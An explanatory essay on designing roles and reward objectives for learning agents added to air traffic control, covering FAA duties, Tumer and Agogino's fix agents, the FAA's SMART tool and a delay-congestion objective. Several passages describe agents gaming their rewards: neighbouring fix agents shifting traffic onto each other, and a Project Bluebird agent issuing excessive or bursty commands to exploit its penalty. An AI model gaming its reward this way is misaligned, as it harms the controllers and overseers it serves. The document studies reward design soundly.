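# Choosing objectives for learning agents added to human-run systems, with air traffic control as the main case

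## What changes when learning agents are added to air traffic control?

Air traffic control keeps aircraft safely apart and organizes their movement between airports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs it in the United States and counted more than 17 million flights in 2025, its busiest year in more than fifteen years (FAA, 2026). People make nearly all the decisions, with help from a good deal of software. A *learning agent* is a program that picks an action, receives a score for the result, and learns to choose actions that score well. Since the 2000s, researchers have proposed adding learning agents to air traffic control, often in roles that did not exist before. A program might be assigned to a single point in the sky and set the spacing of the aircraft that pass through it. An *added agent* is a learning agent in such a new role.

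Somebody has to decide what an added agent is for and which score it should maximise. The people it works with already have their own jobs and objectives. The agent can do what its score rewards and still make a controller's work harder, or move congestion from its own sector to the next. The same problem arises wherever people add learning programs to a system they already run. Air traffic control is a good main case because its rulebooks describe the human jobs in unusual detail.

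### Who does what now

Tower controllers handle a flight on and near the runway, an approach control facility handles its climb, and then an en route centre takes over, often handing the flight to further centres. The sequence reverses on the way down. The FAA's *Air Traffic by the Numbers* (2025) lists 14,264 controllers for this work. A centre's airspace is too large for one person to watch, so each centre splits it into *sectors*, blocks of airspace that one controller or a small team handles.

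Sector controllers keep aircraft apart. The FAA's *Section 5. Pilot/Controller Roles and Responsibilities* puts separation and safety alerts first among their duties, followed by other required services, then additional services where possible. Flying's *Separation Standards* gives the usual minimum separation as 3 to 5 miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically.

Pilots fly the aircraft and are responsible for it. They normally follow a controller's instructions promptly, but the federal rule in eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* gives the pilot "final authority" over the aircraft's operation and allows the pilot to break other flight rules as far as an emergency requires. The two jobs overlap on purpose, and in many cases the FAA expects one person to make up for what the other misses.

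The mission of traffic managers, according to the FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management*, is to "balance air traffic demand with system capacity". They do not separate aircraft. Each en route centre has a traffic management unit, and a national Command Center oversees the units. According to the FAA's *Section 2. Organizational Responsibilities*, a local unit may adjust flows inside its own facility, while the Command Center makes the final decision on measures that cross from one facility to another. The demand comes largely from the airlines, which set the schedules and file the flight plans.

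A sector's capacity is the number of aircraft its controllers can handle well, which is far fewer than would physically fit. The FAA's working figure is the Monitor Alert Parameter. The FAA's *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter* defines it as a trigger value, used to alert staff that a sector's efficiency may suffer during a coming period so that they can investigate. The FAA recommends looking 1.5 to 2.5 hours ahead. The baseline value comes from a workload model, and staff adjust it for storms, turbulence or broken equipment. So the number a simulation would treat as a sector's capacity is, in practice, a judgement about how many aircraft particular controllers can handle on a particular day.

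### Planning horizons and traffic controls

Research on traffic flow sorts decisions into four horizons, by how far ahead they reach.

| Horizon | How far ahead | Typical decision |
|---|---|---|
| Separation assurance | 2 to 30 minutes | Turn one aircraft to keep it clear of another |
| Regional flow | 20 minutes to 2 hours | Widen the spacing of a stream entering a busy sector |
| National flow | 1 to 8 hours | Hold departures across the country for an airport under a storm |
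| Airspace configuration | 6 hours to 1 year | Redraw sectors or routes |

The time horizons overlap, and a flow decision made two hours ahead eventually becomes instructions that a sector controller has to give to aircraft. Proposals for added agents mostly concern the two middle rows. Strict safety rules govern separation, and changes to the airspace have commercial and political consequences.

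On those middle horizons, the agents would use controls that traffic managers already have. One is *miles in trail*, the spacing that aircraft must keep behind one another, typically as they approach a *fix*, a named point in the airspace through which flight plans pass. Spacing sets the rate of flow. At 450 knots (nautical miles per hour), a spacing of 10 nautical miles lets 45 aircraft an hour past the fix, and a spacing of 20 lets through 22 or 23. Wider spacing delays aircraft upstream, which have to slow down, fly detours or circle, quite possibly in someone else's sector. Under the FAA's *Section 7. Traffic Management Initiatives*, two facilities may agree between themselves on up to 10 miles, while a request for 40 or more needs a conference with the Command Center. The agency would like to use miles in trail less, and *Section 1. General*, from its rules for controllers, tells staff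 to prefer time-based metering, which gives each aircraft a time to cross a point, wherever feasible.

*Ground delay* keeps aircraft at the departure airport. In a ground delay program, the Command Center gives each flight an arrival slot and works backwards to a departure time. A flight with a 6 pm slot and two hours of flying should leave at 4 pm, even if the timetable has it leaving at 3:15. *Rerouting* sends a flight off its planned path to avoid a storm or a crowded sector. *Distributed Coordination of Agents For Air Traffic Flow Management*, a research project abstract, says that ground delay saves airlines money and that traffic managers can order it well before the congestion arrives. It says rerouting is useful when the problem is in a small area that aircraft can easily fly around.

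Traffic managers now get AI advice on choices of this kind. In September 2026 the FAA launched SMART, which combines roughly 200 data streams to help them anticipate congestion and bad weather (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*). The FAA extended it to all 22 en route centres in November, after lawmakers had sought a pause in the first rollout around Washington (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers*). *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that early results were 180 rerouted flights, saving an average of ten minutes each. The country has more than 46,000 flights a day, so 180 in seven weeks is far too few to show how the advice affects other flights. Critics complain that the $875 million effort leaves bigger problems with air traffic control unsolved (Rose, 2026, *Aviation regulators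 turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*).

SMART produces recommendations. The research on added agents concerns programs that also adjust their own choices according to how earlier ones turned out.

### How an agent learns from a reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from scores for its own actions, without anyone showing it the right answers. The simplest version keeps a table with one number for each action, V(a), which estimates how good action *a* is. After trying the action and receiving a reward R, the program updates the entry:

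V(a) = (1 − λ)V(a) + λR

The V(a) on the right is the old estimate, and the V(a) on the left is the new one. The learning rate λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the latest reward moves the estimate.

Suppose an agent at a fix can order 10, 20 or 30 miles in trail. Its estimate for 20 miles is −50, λ is 0.1, and the 20-mile order now brings a reward of −30 because there is less congestion and delay than usual. The new estimate is 0.9 × (−50) + 0.1 × (−30) = −48. Most of the time the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, but it occasionally picks another at random, because otherwise an action that did badly early on would never be tried again. The estimates settle after many rounds, usually in a simulator.

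In that formula, aircraft, controllers and safety affect what the agent learns only through R, so the agent will sacrifice anything its designers left out of R whenever doing so raises the score and the list of permitted actions allows it. R also depends on what everyone else did that day. If a neighbouring agent or a controller starts behaving differently, the old estimates are out of date. A larger λ reduces the weight of past data faster, but it also gives more weight to a single freak thunderstorm.

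### Tumer's three challenges

Kagan Tumer, a researcher at Oregon State University, set out what stands between such programs and real airspace in a short position paper whose newest references date from 2013. Tumer, in *Learning Agents for Air Traffic Coordination*, starts from the observation that congestion comes partly from how people use the airspace, so that better decisions could add capacity with little or no physical expansion. (The paper speaks of 87,000 flights a day, nearly twice the FAA's current figure. It probably includes flights under visual rules, of which the FAA counted another 14.5 million in fiscal 2024.)

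The first challenge is choosing the agents' role. A designer can give agents existing jobs, so that each one represents an aircraft or a controller, or can create new agents that influence what pilots and controllers do, for example by forcing ground holds. Tumer thinks the second approach suits air traffic because new agents do not directly conflict with well-defined human roles. Traffic managers might reply that they already have a well-defined role in setting miles in trail. Tumer also warns that designers must choose the new agents' "objectives and purpose" so that they create no unintended conflicts among the agents or between agents and humans.

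Thousands of agents would also have to work together, making decisions that a pilot or controller can understand and that serve the goals of the whole system, such as more safety and less delay. Tumer requires that the system as a whole behave as desired when each agent achieves its own objective. This is hard to guarantee, because an agent scored on its own airspace may do well there at everyone else's expense. If it is scored on the whole system instead, its own effect on the score may be too small to detect among those of thousands of others. Difference rewards, which score an agent by what its own action changed, are one remedy. Tumer grants that the coordination results so far still have to scale to thousands of agents, cover agents of different kinds, and work when each agent has limited information.

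The third challenge is an environment that changes quickly. The best action changes with weather, equipment failures and human decisions, none of which an agent controls. Many learning algorithms have guarantees that hold only if the environment is stationary, meaning that the same action keeps having the same range of results. Several agents learning at once break that condition, since each is part of the others' environment. Tumer notes that single-agent methods often work anyway when the change is slow enough. According to the paper, air traffic control needs stronger assurance, from methods that guarantee the agents will learn the right behaviour and stay within set safety bounds while they learn.

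Tumer concludes that designers should find the right places to insert agents and focus on "what" the agents learn rather than "how" they learn it. *Distributed Coordination of Agents For Air Traffic Flow Management* describes the same shift, and distinguishes advances in learning algorithms from the rewards that tie those algorithms to a physical system. There is a good argument for this, since a learning rule raises whatever score it receives, and a better rule raises a badly chosen score faster. But the third challenge fits poorly with this advice, because guarantees in a changing environment depend heavily on how agents learn. The claim seems most defensible as one about order, meaning that designers should settle the agents' job and reward first because no algorithm will repair a mistake in either. The position paper reports no experiment of its own, so the claim is only an argument so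 far.

### Two meanings of "conflict"

In aviation, a *traffic conflict* occurs when two aircraft are on course to come closer than the required separation. Controllers routinely resolve these conflicts by turning, climbing or slowing one of the aircraft. Tumer's "unintended conflicts" are *objective conflicts*, in which one party, human or program, gains by its own measure while making another's task or the whole system worse. An objective conflict can occur without a traffic conflict, as when two agents work against each other while every aircraft stays 20 miles from the next. Aircraft can also converge when everyone involved has the same objective.

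Suppose two agents manage neighbouring fixes, A and B, each leading into a sector with a limit of 15 aircraft, and each agent's reward depends only on congestion in its own sector. The forecast for one quarter of an hour shows 18 aircraft in A's sector and 14 in B's. Agent A reroutes four flights towards B, which leaves 14 in its own sector and 18 in B's. Agent B then reroutes four flights back. The counts are back where they began and some flights have longer routes, yet each move raised the reward of the agent that made it. Holding two of A's flights on the ground and moving one to B would have left 15 in each sector, but neither agent's reward gives it a reason to prefer that to rerouting traffic into the other's sector.

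Human-run facilities have similar disputes, and FAA procedure requires the facility that wants a restriction to explore alternatives and justify the request. If two facilities cannot agree on a small spacing restriction, the Command Center decides. Learning agents have no equivalent way to settle disputes unless their designers build one, or make the burden on the neighbour part of each agent's reward.

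An agent's order can make sense for one sector but disrupt a controller's work in another. For example, a controller may be merging two streams of traffic over a fix, with the aircraft 8 miles apart and a gap for a departure climbing out of a nearby airport. An agent, acting on a forecast of congestion further along, orders 20 miles in trail. This helps the next sector, but the controller now has to undo the sequence, slow or turn a dozen aircraft and find a new place for the departure, with more radio calls and probably more traffic conflicts. The FAA tells controllers to enforce traffic management restrictions but gives those restrictions no priority over separation or the "procedural integrity of the sector", so the controller may properly deliver less spacing than the agent ordered. The agent then receives a reward for traffic that its order only partly produced. Unless its designers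 allowed for this, it updates its estimate for 20 miles as if the aircraft had actually flown 20 miles apart.

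## Which job should an added agent be given?

A designer has to choose an agent's job before its reward, because the job determines which actions the agent can take and whose work they affect. Tumer gives two options: the agent can do the job of an existing party, such as an aircraft, a controller or an airport, or it can be a new party that influences what the existing ones do.

The same choice arises in road traffic. Tumer notes that a self-driving car overlaps more directly with the driver's role than new air traffic agents do with human roles. An example of the second option would be an adaptive signal on a motorway slip road, which controls when drivers may join but leaves the driving to them.

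### Agents that take over an existing job

Tumer calls giving the agent an existing job the more "natural" approach, and it has practical advantages. The job comes with a set of permitted actions, a standard way of communicating them and rules about who is responsible. Some people already do it well, so a designer can compare the agent's decisions with theirs.

*Free flight*, a proposal that US aviation planners took up in the 1990s, is the most ambitious way to move decisions into the aircraft. Pilots would choose their own path and speed during a flight, and controllers would restrict them only where separation, airport capacity or safety required it. Some versions also move responsibility for separation from controllers to the aircraft. AgentFly, a simulation system from the Czech Technical University in Prague, gives each aircraft a software agent that plans its route and negotiates changes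 with nearby aircraft to keep them from coming too close. These agents mainly plan and negotiate, but a program that learns from rewards could fill the same role.

Making each aircraft an agent moves decisions to the parties who know most about a flight. The crew and the airline know its fuel, weight and connections, and two aircraft on converging paths can resolve the conflict between themselves without waiting for a central plan. In *Adaptive Management of Air Traffic Flow*, Tumer and Agogino (2008) accept that a system this distributed has the most potential for improving flow, but they also consider it the most radical departure from the current system, with "tremendous difficulties" over scheduling, airport capacity and the political consequences of its effect on controllers. If thirty aircraft each take the fastest route to the same runway, they still have to land one at a time, and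 someone has to decide the order. Each airline would like the order to favour its own flights, so agents that represent aircraft may reproduce the airlines' disagreements.

Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic service NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, instead trains its agents to do the work of the tactical controller, who watches a sector and issues the turns, climbs and descents that keep aircraft apart. The project has run trials of these agents with human controllers. The job suits a learning program in some ways, because it has clear rules and a fixed vocabulary of instructions, and the effects of a bad turn usually appear within minutes, while those of a ground delay can take hours.

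But separation is also the duty with the strictest safety rules, and a person has little time to catch a mistake. If an agent and a controller share a sector, they can send incompatible instructions to the same aircraft. Giving the agent the whole sector avoids that, although it still has to hand aircraft over to controllers in neighboring sectors.

### Agents that shape what others do

Tumer's preference for new roles in air traffic is well founded. One decision about spacing affects every aircraft in a stream, so a few agents can influence a lot of traffic. The agents can work far enough ahead for a person to review an order before it takes effect. If they perform badly, the operator can switch them off, because pilots and controllers still have their jobs, procedures and skills. It would be harder to switch off an agent that had done a controller's job for five years, because the controllers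 might be out of practice or gone.

On the other hand, a shaping agent has an effect only through what people do with its orders, so its own contribution is harder to measure. Because nobody has held exactly this job before, designers also have no human record to compare it with and have to invent the limits on its authority.

### Why Tumer and Agogino put agents at fixes

Tumer and Adrian Agogino, a researcher at NASA Ames, wanted to improve on central planning that forecasts traffic one to six hours ahead. They argue that such planning responds slowly to weather and airport problems, so a small local delay can spread across a region. In 2005, weather, routing decisions and airport conditions caused 437,667 delays in the United States, averaging about 44 minutes.

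Aircraft were the obvious choice of agent, as they admit. The actions would be intuitive, such as a change of speed or altitude, and each aircraft could have its own *policy*, a learned rule for choosing actions. But more than 40,000 aircraft fly on a typical day, and no single one would meet enough different situations to learn at a reasonable speed. This objection is weaker today, since many agents can share one policy and learn from one another's flights. It has not gone away, because 40,000 agents still affect one another's results. (Tumer's position paper cites three works as examples of aircraft as agents. At least two of them, from 2007 and 2008, actually put the agents at fixes.)

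Tumer and Agogino instead made each agent responsible for the aircraft passing through one fix. They give four reasons:

1. The number of agents can vary with need. Agents could come "live" around an area where bad weather is developing, and there need be none elsewhere. In the simulations, 40 agents dealt with 300 aircraft.
2. A fix stays in one place, so its agent can collect data there and match its actions to the rewards that followed. An agent on an aircraft might be over Ohio at noon and over Colorado by mid-afternoon, with different traffic around it.
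3. Flight plans are sequences of fixes, so an agent at a fix can affect the pattern of traffic.
4. The agents fit into current routing procedures. They can serve as tools that help controllers "rather than compete with or replace them".

The reasons about data and influence seem sound, but they have drawbacks. An agent that is active only in storms collects data only in storms, and it may have little relevant data when the next storm is different. The fourth reason also depends on keeping the agents' role small. Tumer and Agogino were already considering agents for whole sectors, which would have more opportunity to control the flow. Each controller is responsible for a sector, so this extra influence would bring the agent closer to doing the human job that assigning agents to fixes was supposed to leave alone.

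They offered three kinds of action, again to make the agents acceptable to people. An organization or a sector controller may be comfortable with only one form of flow control, and agents that cannot conform to this "will not be used". Each kind of action had its own experiment, so the people installing the system, not the agent, would choose between, say, spacing and rerouting.

| Order | Options in the simulations | Who has to act on it | What they can no longer do |
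|---|---|---|---|
| Miles in trail | 0, 25 or 50 miles | Controllers handling aircraft on the way to the fix | Send aircraft through closer together, even when it is safe |
| Ground delay | None, 2 hours or 4 hours | Tower controllers, pilots and airlines | Let the flight leave on time |
| Rerouting | Divert each flight with a probability of 0%, 50% or 100% | Pilots, and controllers along the new route | Keep to the filed route, or to the traffic they had planned for |

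At the 50% setting, chance determines which of two similar flights takes the detour. This may work well for the total flow, but Tumer wants agents whose decisions a pilot or controller can understand. The 2008 paper also lists fairness between airlines as a critical issue. A dispatcher, the airline employee who plans and follows flights, might not accept that a flight was given a longer route by chance.

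### Do shaping agents stay out of human roles?

Tumer claims that new agents do not "directly conflict with well-defined human roles", which is defensible if read literally. None of the three orders requires an aircraft to turn immediately or removes the controller's duty to keep aircraft apart. Tumer and Agogino's agents plan between twenty minutes and eight hours ahead, which is mostly earlier than a sector controller makes decisions.

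Their orders still change the controller's job. Suppose six aircraft are approaching a fix at 450 knots, 10 miles apart, and the agent orders them to be 25 miles apart. The second aircraft has to drop back by 15 miles, the third by 30 and the sixth by 75, which is ten minutes of flying. The delays total half an hour, and the controller has to absorb them by slowing aircraft or sending them on detours. The controller must still separate these aircraft from everything else in the sector, but has fewer ways to do it because of the spacing order.

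A ground delay limits the pilot too. The pilot's final authority includes the right to refuse to take off, but a pilot who thinks a two-hour delay is pointless cannot simply leave.

An added agent's job overlaps most with that of traffic managers, who already set spacing, ground delays and reroutes. An agent that sets miles-in-trail spacing affects the controller's job but takes over part of the traffic manager's, so whether its role is new depends on which job it is compared with. The agent could also have more authority than the staff who do this work now. If it worked on the boundary between two facilities and could order 50-mile spacing on its own, it could do something that staff on either side can do only after a conference with the Command Center.

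A further complication arises when several agents affect one flight. A flight plan passes through many fixes, and the agent at one fix might order a two-hour ground delay while the agent at another orders four hours. Somebody has to decide whether the aircraft waits two, four or six hours. Tumer and Agogino knew of these interactions and were studying how one agent's action restricts another's.

Human traffic managers constrain controllers and pilots every day, so a shaping agent that constrains them does not necessarily create a conflict of objectives. If a restriction prevents an overload in the next sector and only slightly disrupts this one, the whole system benefits. But human facilities have to justify their restrictions and can take disputes to the Command Center. An agent with the same power and no such procedure would leave its neighbours with less protection than they have now.

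Tumer's claim is true if it means only that shaping agents can leave controllers and pilots in their jobs, but not if it also means that the agents will not interfere with their work. Tumer probably intended the weaker reading, since the warning about unintended conflicts follows two sentences later.

### The FAA's SMART tool

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) is an attempt to add a shaping role to real air traffic control. It began limited operation on September 21, 2026, with flights at Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. The FAA's *SMART One Pager* describes it as a "planning layer" that works alongside existing systems.

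SMART is meant for decisions about routes and timing before flights depart. AVweb's *FAA Turns to AI To Ease ATC Strain*, written before the FAA had chosen a supplier, described resolving problems hours in advance, so SMART would plan about as far ahead as Tumer and Agogino's fix agents. It has much less authority, because those simulated agents gave orders, while SMART leads to recommendations.

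According to Pope, FAA specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send scheduling recommendations to the Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. The Command Center passes them to the facilities responsible for the affected airspace, where local managers decide whether to act on them. Controllers remain responsible for separation throughout.

Accounts differ on whether SMART or the specialists who use it make the recommendations. In its launch announcement, the FAA described a platform that combines data streams "to produce recommendations". But in General Aviation News' *FAA Launches New AI Air Traffic Control Tool* (2026), agency officials say that specialists use the platform to see future conditions and then make the recommendations themselves. In that case, SMART mostly supplies a forecast. If SMART makes the recommendations, the specialists' job is to check them,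 and a busy specialist may approve them too easily.

The local manager's right to refuse also leaves some questions open. Many reroutes cross several facilities, and the Command Center normally makes the final decision on those. Pope's account does not cover what happens if one centre accepts a reroute and the next refuses it. It is also unclear what a controller may do once a manager has accepted a recommendation. In a letter of October 9, published by the office of Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026), more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA whether controllers and traffic management specialists could override a recommendation after local leadership had accepted it, and how the override would be recorded.

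#### What officials and the maker say it is for

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has presented AI as help for the people who run the airspace. In CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*, he said that "AI is a tool, but we do not replace humans" and that software would help controllers move flights around to avoid delays. The Jerusalem Post's *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool* reports that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford expects "much better decisions" from better decision-making tools. In the FAA's announcement that it had selected Air Space Intelligence to build SMART, the company's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, said it would support controllers and contribute to a safer, more predictive and more efficient system.

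The *SMART One Pager* adds the purpose of supporting the industry's growth and getting the most out of existing airspace capacity. This fits with helping controllers as long as better planning prevents overloads. It fits less well if the FAA uses the improvement to schedule more flights, because sectors would then spend more of the day close to their limits. An agent meant to help controllers but scored on the number of flights could score well without helping them.

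The early results do not settle which purpose has priority. Besides the ten minutes saved per rerouted flight, the FAA reports an average saving of nearly 80 gallons of fuel. Both figures measure benefits to the rerouted flights, not the workload of controllers on the new routes.

#### Objections and support

On the day SMART launched, Representative Don Beyer, who co-chairs the Congressional AI Caucus and whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, called for the FAA to suspend it. In a statement from his office, *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA* (2026), he said he had heard that controllers had no part in designing the tool and no training on it before it was adopted, and that they had been told it could adjust schedules and perhaps even routes. He demanded proof of safety through controller feedback and independently verified stress tests, and rejected AI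 as a substitute for rebuilding the controller workforce.

This goes further than the role the FAA describes, in which the tool's recommendations pass through a specialist, the Command Center and a local manager before schedules change. If controllers had heard that the tool adjusts schedules by itself, the FAA had at least failed to explain its role to them. Controllers who believe the software has already changed the schedule will probably treat its output differently from those who know that a manager can refuse it.

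*Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that a conversation with Bedford eased some of Beyer's worries. Later in October, though, Beyer was one of the six representatives who led the call for a pause (*Ocasio-Cortez, McClain Delaney, Beyer, Mfume, Subramanyam, and Elfreth Lead Calls to Pause*, Office of Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). The letter's signatories wrote that several sources had told them frontline staff learned of the rollout only days in advance, or not at all. They also warned of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations, particularly when overworked. These reports of controllers' complaints are second-hand, but the FAA could easily confirm or correct them.

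The controllers' union has supported new technology in general. In an April 2026 interview with NPR, Nick Daniels, president of the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, called it a "force multiplier" and did not expect it to compete with controllers for their jobs. He said that when technology handles more of the routine work, controllers can handle more of the critical work. He was speaking about the wider modernization, five months before the launch, so his remarks are not an endorsement of SMART. In their letter, the lawmakers asked the FAA whether and how it had consulted the union.

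Air Space Intelligence's earlier tool at Alaska Airlines suggests routes, and dispatchers decide whether to use them. Bret Peyton of Alaska told NPR's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) that the dispatchers were sceptical at first but came round fairly quickly once they saw results. This is encouraging evidence that people will accept an agent in this role. It is weaker evidence about conflicts between objectives, because an airline dispatcher works for one company and can judge a route by how it benefits that company's flights. The FAA also has to consider the other airlines and the controllers who will receive the traffic.

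The FAA expanded the program nationwide on November 10, 50 days into a planned 90-day evaluation. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency's announcement left the questions about testing and training unanswered. Eight weeks earlier, Duffy had promised "a slow roll into the airspace" (Ryan, *Duffy: AI Will Assist, Not Replace, Air Traffic Controllers*, 2026). A fast rollout is less dangerous for a program with a modest role than for one that separates aircraft. But the modest role does not make the evaluation unnecessary, because it was the FAA's chance to learn how the recommendations affect people who had no part in choosing them.

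### Questions to settle about a role

**How far ahead does the agent act?** The answer should include how long a person has to check its decision. A recommendation two hours before departure leaves time for a phone call to the next centre. If the forecast changes and a revised plan arrives ten minutes before departure, the manager still has the formal right to refuse it but may not have time to do so. A designer can set a deadline after which the agent cannot change its advice.

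**What authority does it have?** A manager may have to approve each piece of the agent's advice, or the advice may take effect unless someone objects, which gives the agent much more influence during a busy shift. Calling the agent's output "advice" can also have legal consequences. The lawmakers pointed to a White House budget office memorandum that classes AI in "traffic control systems" as high-impact and requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, and operator training. They asked whether the Department of Transportation had put SMART in that class. An agency could argue that a planning tool doesn't control anything, so the designer should describe what happens to recommendations in practice, including how often people reject them.

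**Which human duties does the agent overlap with?** Designers can find the overlap by going through the existing jobs one at a time and asking what each person will have to do differently after the agent acts. A miles-in-trail agent affects the traffic manager who used to set the spacing, the controller who has to produce it and the pilot who has to slow down. Asking only whether the agent replaces controllers would miss most of these effects. The people affected should also see the design before launch, since they are most likely to notice a clash with their duties.

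**Who answers for the outcome?** Suppose a reroute sends ten extra flights into a sector, and the controller there lets two of them come too close. The controller is responsible for keeping flights separated but did not choose the traffic. A company built the forecast, a specialist in Washington recommended the reroute and a manager accepted it. Each of them could reasonably blame someone else. To determine responsibility, investigators would need a record of each recommendation, who accepted it and what that person knew at the time. The lawmakers asked the FAA whether it keeps one.

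## What should the system objective contain, and who decides?

Once an added agent has a job, someone has to define a good result for everyone. The *system objective*, written G, is the single score designers use to judge the whole system's performance. Designers usually derive the agents' rewards from G, so a mistake in G affects all of them.

Such a mistake does more harm when the agents optimise G well. Agents that optimise G perfectly err in the same direction every time the same trade-off comes up, whereas badly coordinated agents err in different directions and some of their errors cancel out. Suppose G leaves out the number of radio calls a controller has to make, and a stream of small adjustments saves a few seconds of delay. Every agent will then order small adjustments on every shift. The controllers could not report this as a malfunction, because the agents would be doing what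 G rewards. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls reward design very challenging in practice and notes that an optimiser can exploit a reward function in ways its designers did not want.

### Delay, congestion and the weight between them

Agogino and Tumer gave their fix agents a compact system objective in *A Multiagent Approach to Managing Air Traffic Flow* (2012):

G = −(B + αC)

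The system objective is G = −(B + αC), where B is the total delay and C is a congestion penalty. C is calculated by squaring the number of aircraft above capacity in each sector and adding up the results. A sector at or below capacity adds nothing. The weight α, set to 5, determines how much congestion matters compared with delay. Because of the minus sign, G is highest when the combined cost, B + αC, is lowest.

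There is a judgement in each part of this. One sector with four aircraft too many costs 16 before weighting, while four sectors with one too many cost 4 between them, so the formula favours spreading an overload thinly over several controllers. If B simply adds up minutes, an hour's delay for one flight counts the same as a minute each for sixty flights. And with delay in minutes and α at 5, the first aircraft over a sector's limit costs as much as 5 minutes of delay, the second another 15 and the third another 25. (The units matter. A programmer who switched to seconds and left α at 5 would make congestion sixty times less important.)

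To see what the weight does, suppose three fixes each have 5 aircraft bound for the same sector, which has a capacity of 10. The agent at each fix can send all 5, or hold 2 for 10 minutes each so that they arrive after the peak, when the sector has room.

| Fixes that hold | Aircraft in the sector | Delay B (minutes) | Squared excess C | Cost at α = 1 | Cost at α = 5 | Cost at α = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
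| 0 | 15 | 0 | 25 | **25** | 125 | 625 |
| 1 | 13 | 20 | 9 | 29 | 65 | 245 |
| 2 | 11 | 40 | 1 | 41 | **45** | 65 |
| 3 | 9 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | **60** |

With the same traffic, agents and options, no fixes should hold when α = 1, two should when α = 5, and all three should when α = 25.

With α = 1, perfectly obedient agents send 15 aircraft into a sector meant for 10, and the controller there could fairly say that the agents were working against them. With α = 25, the agents add 20 minutes of delay to remove one aircraft above a limit that the FAA itself treats as a trigger for a closer look, and the airlines would object. The designer has some room for error, because two fixes should hold aircraft at any α between 2.5 and 20. Below 1.25 none should, between 1.25 and 2.5 one should, and above 20 all three should. Agogino and Tumer also varied α in their simulations, whose results come later.

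### Fairness, workload and pilots

Agogino and Tumer say that their G leaves out fairness between airlines. In the example, any two of the three fixes can do the holding at a cost of 45. If the agents settle on the same two every day, and one airline sends most of its flights through them, that airline bears most of the delay while G stays at its best possible value. If the fixes took turns, each would hold twice every three days and the total cost would be the same.

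Real networks are more complicated, but some evidence suggests that fairness adds little delay there too. MIT News' *Making the air fair* reports a study by Dimitris Bertsimas and Shubham Gupta, who re-ran six days of American traffic from 2004 to 2006 under rules that let airlines swap time slots. The data covered the 55 biggest airports and the five biggest airlines. Evening out the swaps between airlines changed total delay by 0.1% on average, and by no more than 1.0% on any day. Six days is a small sample, and an equal number of swaps is only one idea of fairness.

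There are several other fairness rules, and *Delay Mitigation in Air Traffic Flow Management* (2020) names two that researchers have traditionally used. *Max-min fairness* makes the worst-off airline as well off as possible. *Proportional fairness* accepts a change if the airlines' percentage gains add up to more than their percentage losses. A small airline with three flights, all badly delayed, would probably prefer max-min fairness. The paper criticizes other researchers for treating fairness as equity without a proper framework for it, and notes that "it is not always clear what is fairness".

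Leaving fairness out may also prevent a system from being used. *An Incentive Compatible, Efficient Market for Air Traffic Flow Management* (2013) quotes earlier researchers who found that most proposals for cutting delay costs had not been implemented, ostensibly because of fairness. Bertsimas told MIT News that a system people see as unfair is not stable. More recently, *Regulation Zero 2* (2026), a paper on flow planning, describes models whose objectives include delay, noise, passengers' onward connections and fairness across airlines.

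G = −(B + αC) covers controller workload only through the count of aircraft. In a sector with a capacity of 10, ten aircraft that a controller has to merge into one stream add nothing to C, just like ten aircraft cruising in parallel. Holding aircraft also takes work. If G counted that work as equal to more than 10 minutes of delay per held aircraft, only one fix in the example should hold at α = 5, not two. Controllers could help to judge whether 10 minutes is a sensible figure, but their knowledge is not easy to add. *Regulation Zero 2* notes that methods that assign slots flight by flight make controllers' intuition harder to build in.

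Pilots' preferences are missing too. Ten minutes at the gate and ten minutes circling with a shrinking fuel reserve both count as ten minutes of B, and a smooth route counts the same as a turbulent one of equal length. *Modeling Cyber-Physical Human Systems* (2019), which simulates pilots who share the airspace with unmanned aircraft, represents the pilots' preferences and goals as a weighted sum of six terms. Two count the other aircraft inside a pilot's collision and separation zones. The paper calls a formal procedure for choosing such a reward "an open area of research".

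A designer could add terms for all this, but each term needs a weight, which is another exchange rate that somebody has to defend. Leaving a term out sets its weight to zero, and that choice needs defending too.

### Weights in two recent systems

Researchers still set most of these weights by hand. Two papers from January 2026 show how, both on separating or steering individual aircraft.

One example comes from Project Bluebird, whose agents do a tactical controller's work. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to steer two aircraft through an artificial sector. Every six seconds the agent could turn one of the aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Its reward was a weighted sum of penalties, plus bonuses at the end for getting the aircraft out correctly, keeping them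 inside the sector and issuing fewer than 30 commands per aircraft.

In one version, the agent had no penalty for issuing commands and no bonus for issuing few. It kept the aircraft near the centre of their routes by constantly turning them left and right, which no controller could do, and issued an average of 113 commands per run. The team then added a penalty that is largest just after a command and fades to zero over a minute, and the average fell to 14.5. Their reasons for limiting commands are pilot workload, controller workload and radio frequency load, and they note that other research on learning agents for air traffic control often omits this goal.

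The team knew that the penalty is an imperfect measure of workload. Because it fades slowly, the agent is penalized least when it issues its commands in quick succession. In one run it gave seven consecutive orders to turn right 10 degrees, where a controller would give a single order to turn right 70. The researchers solved part of the workload problem outside the reward, by adding a program that combines each burst of commands into one instruction, which brought the average down to 7.2.

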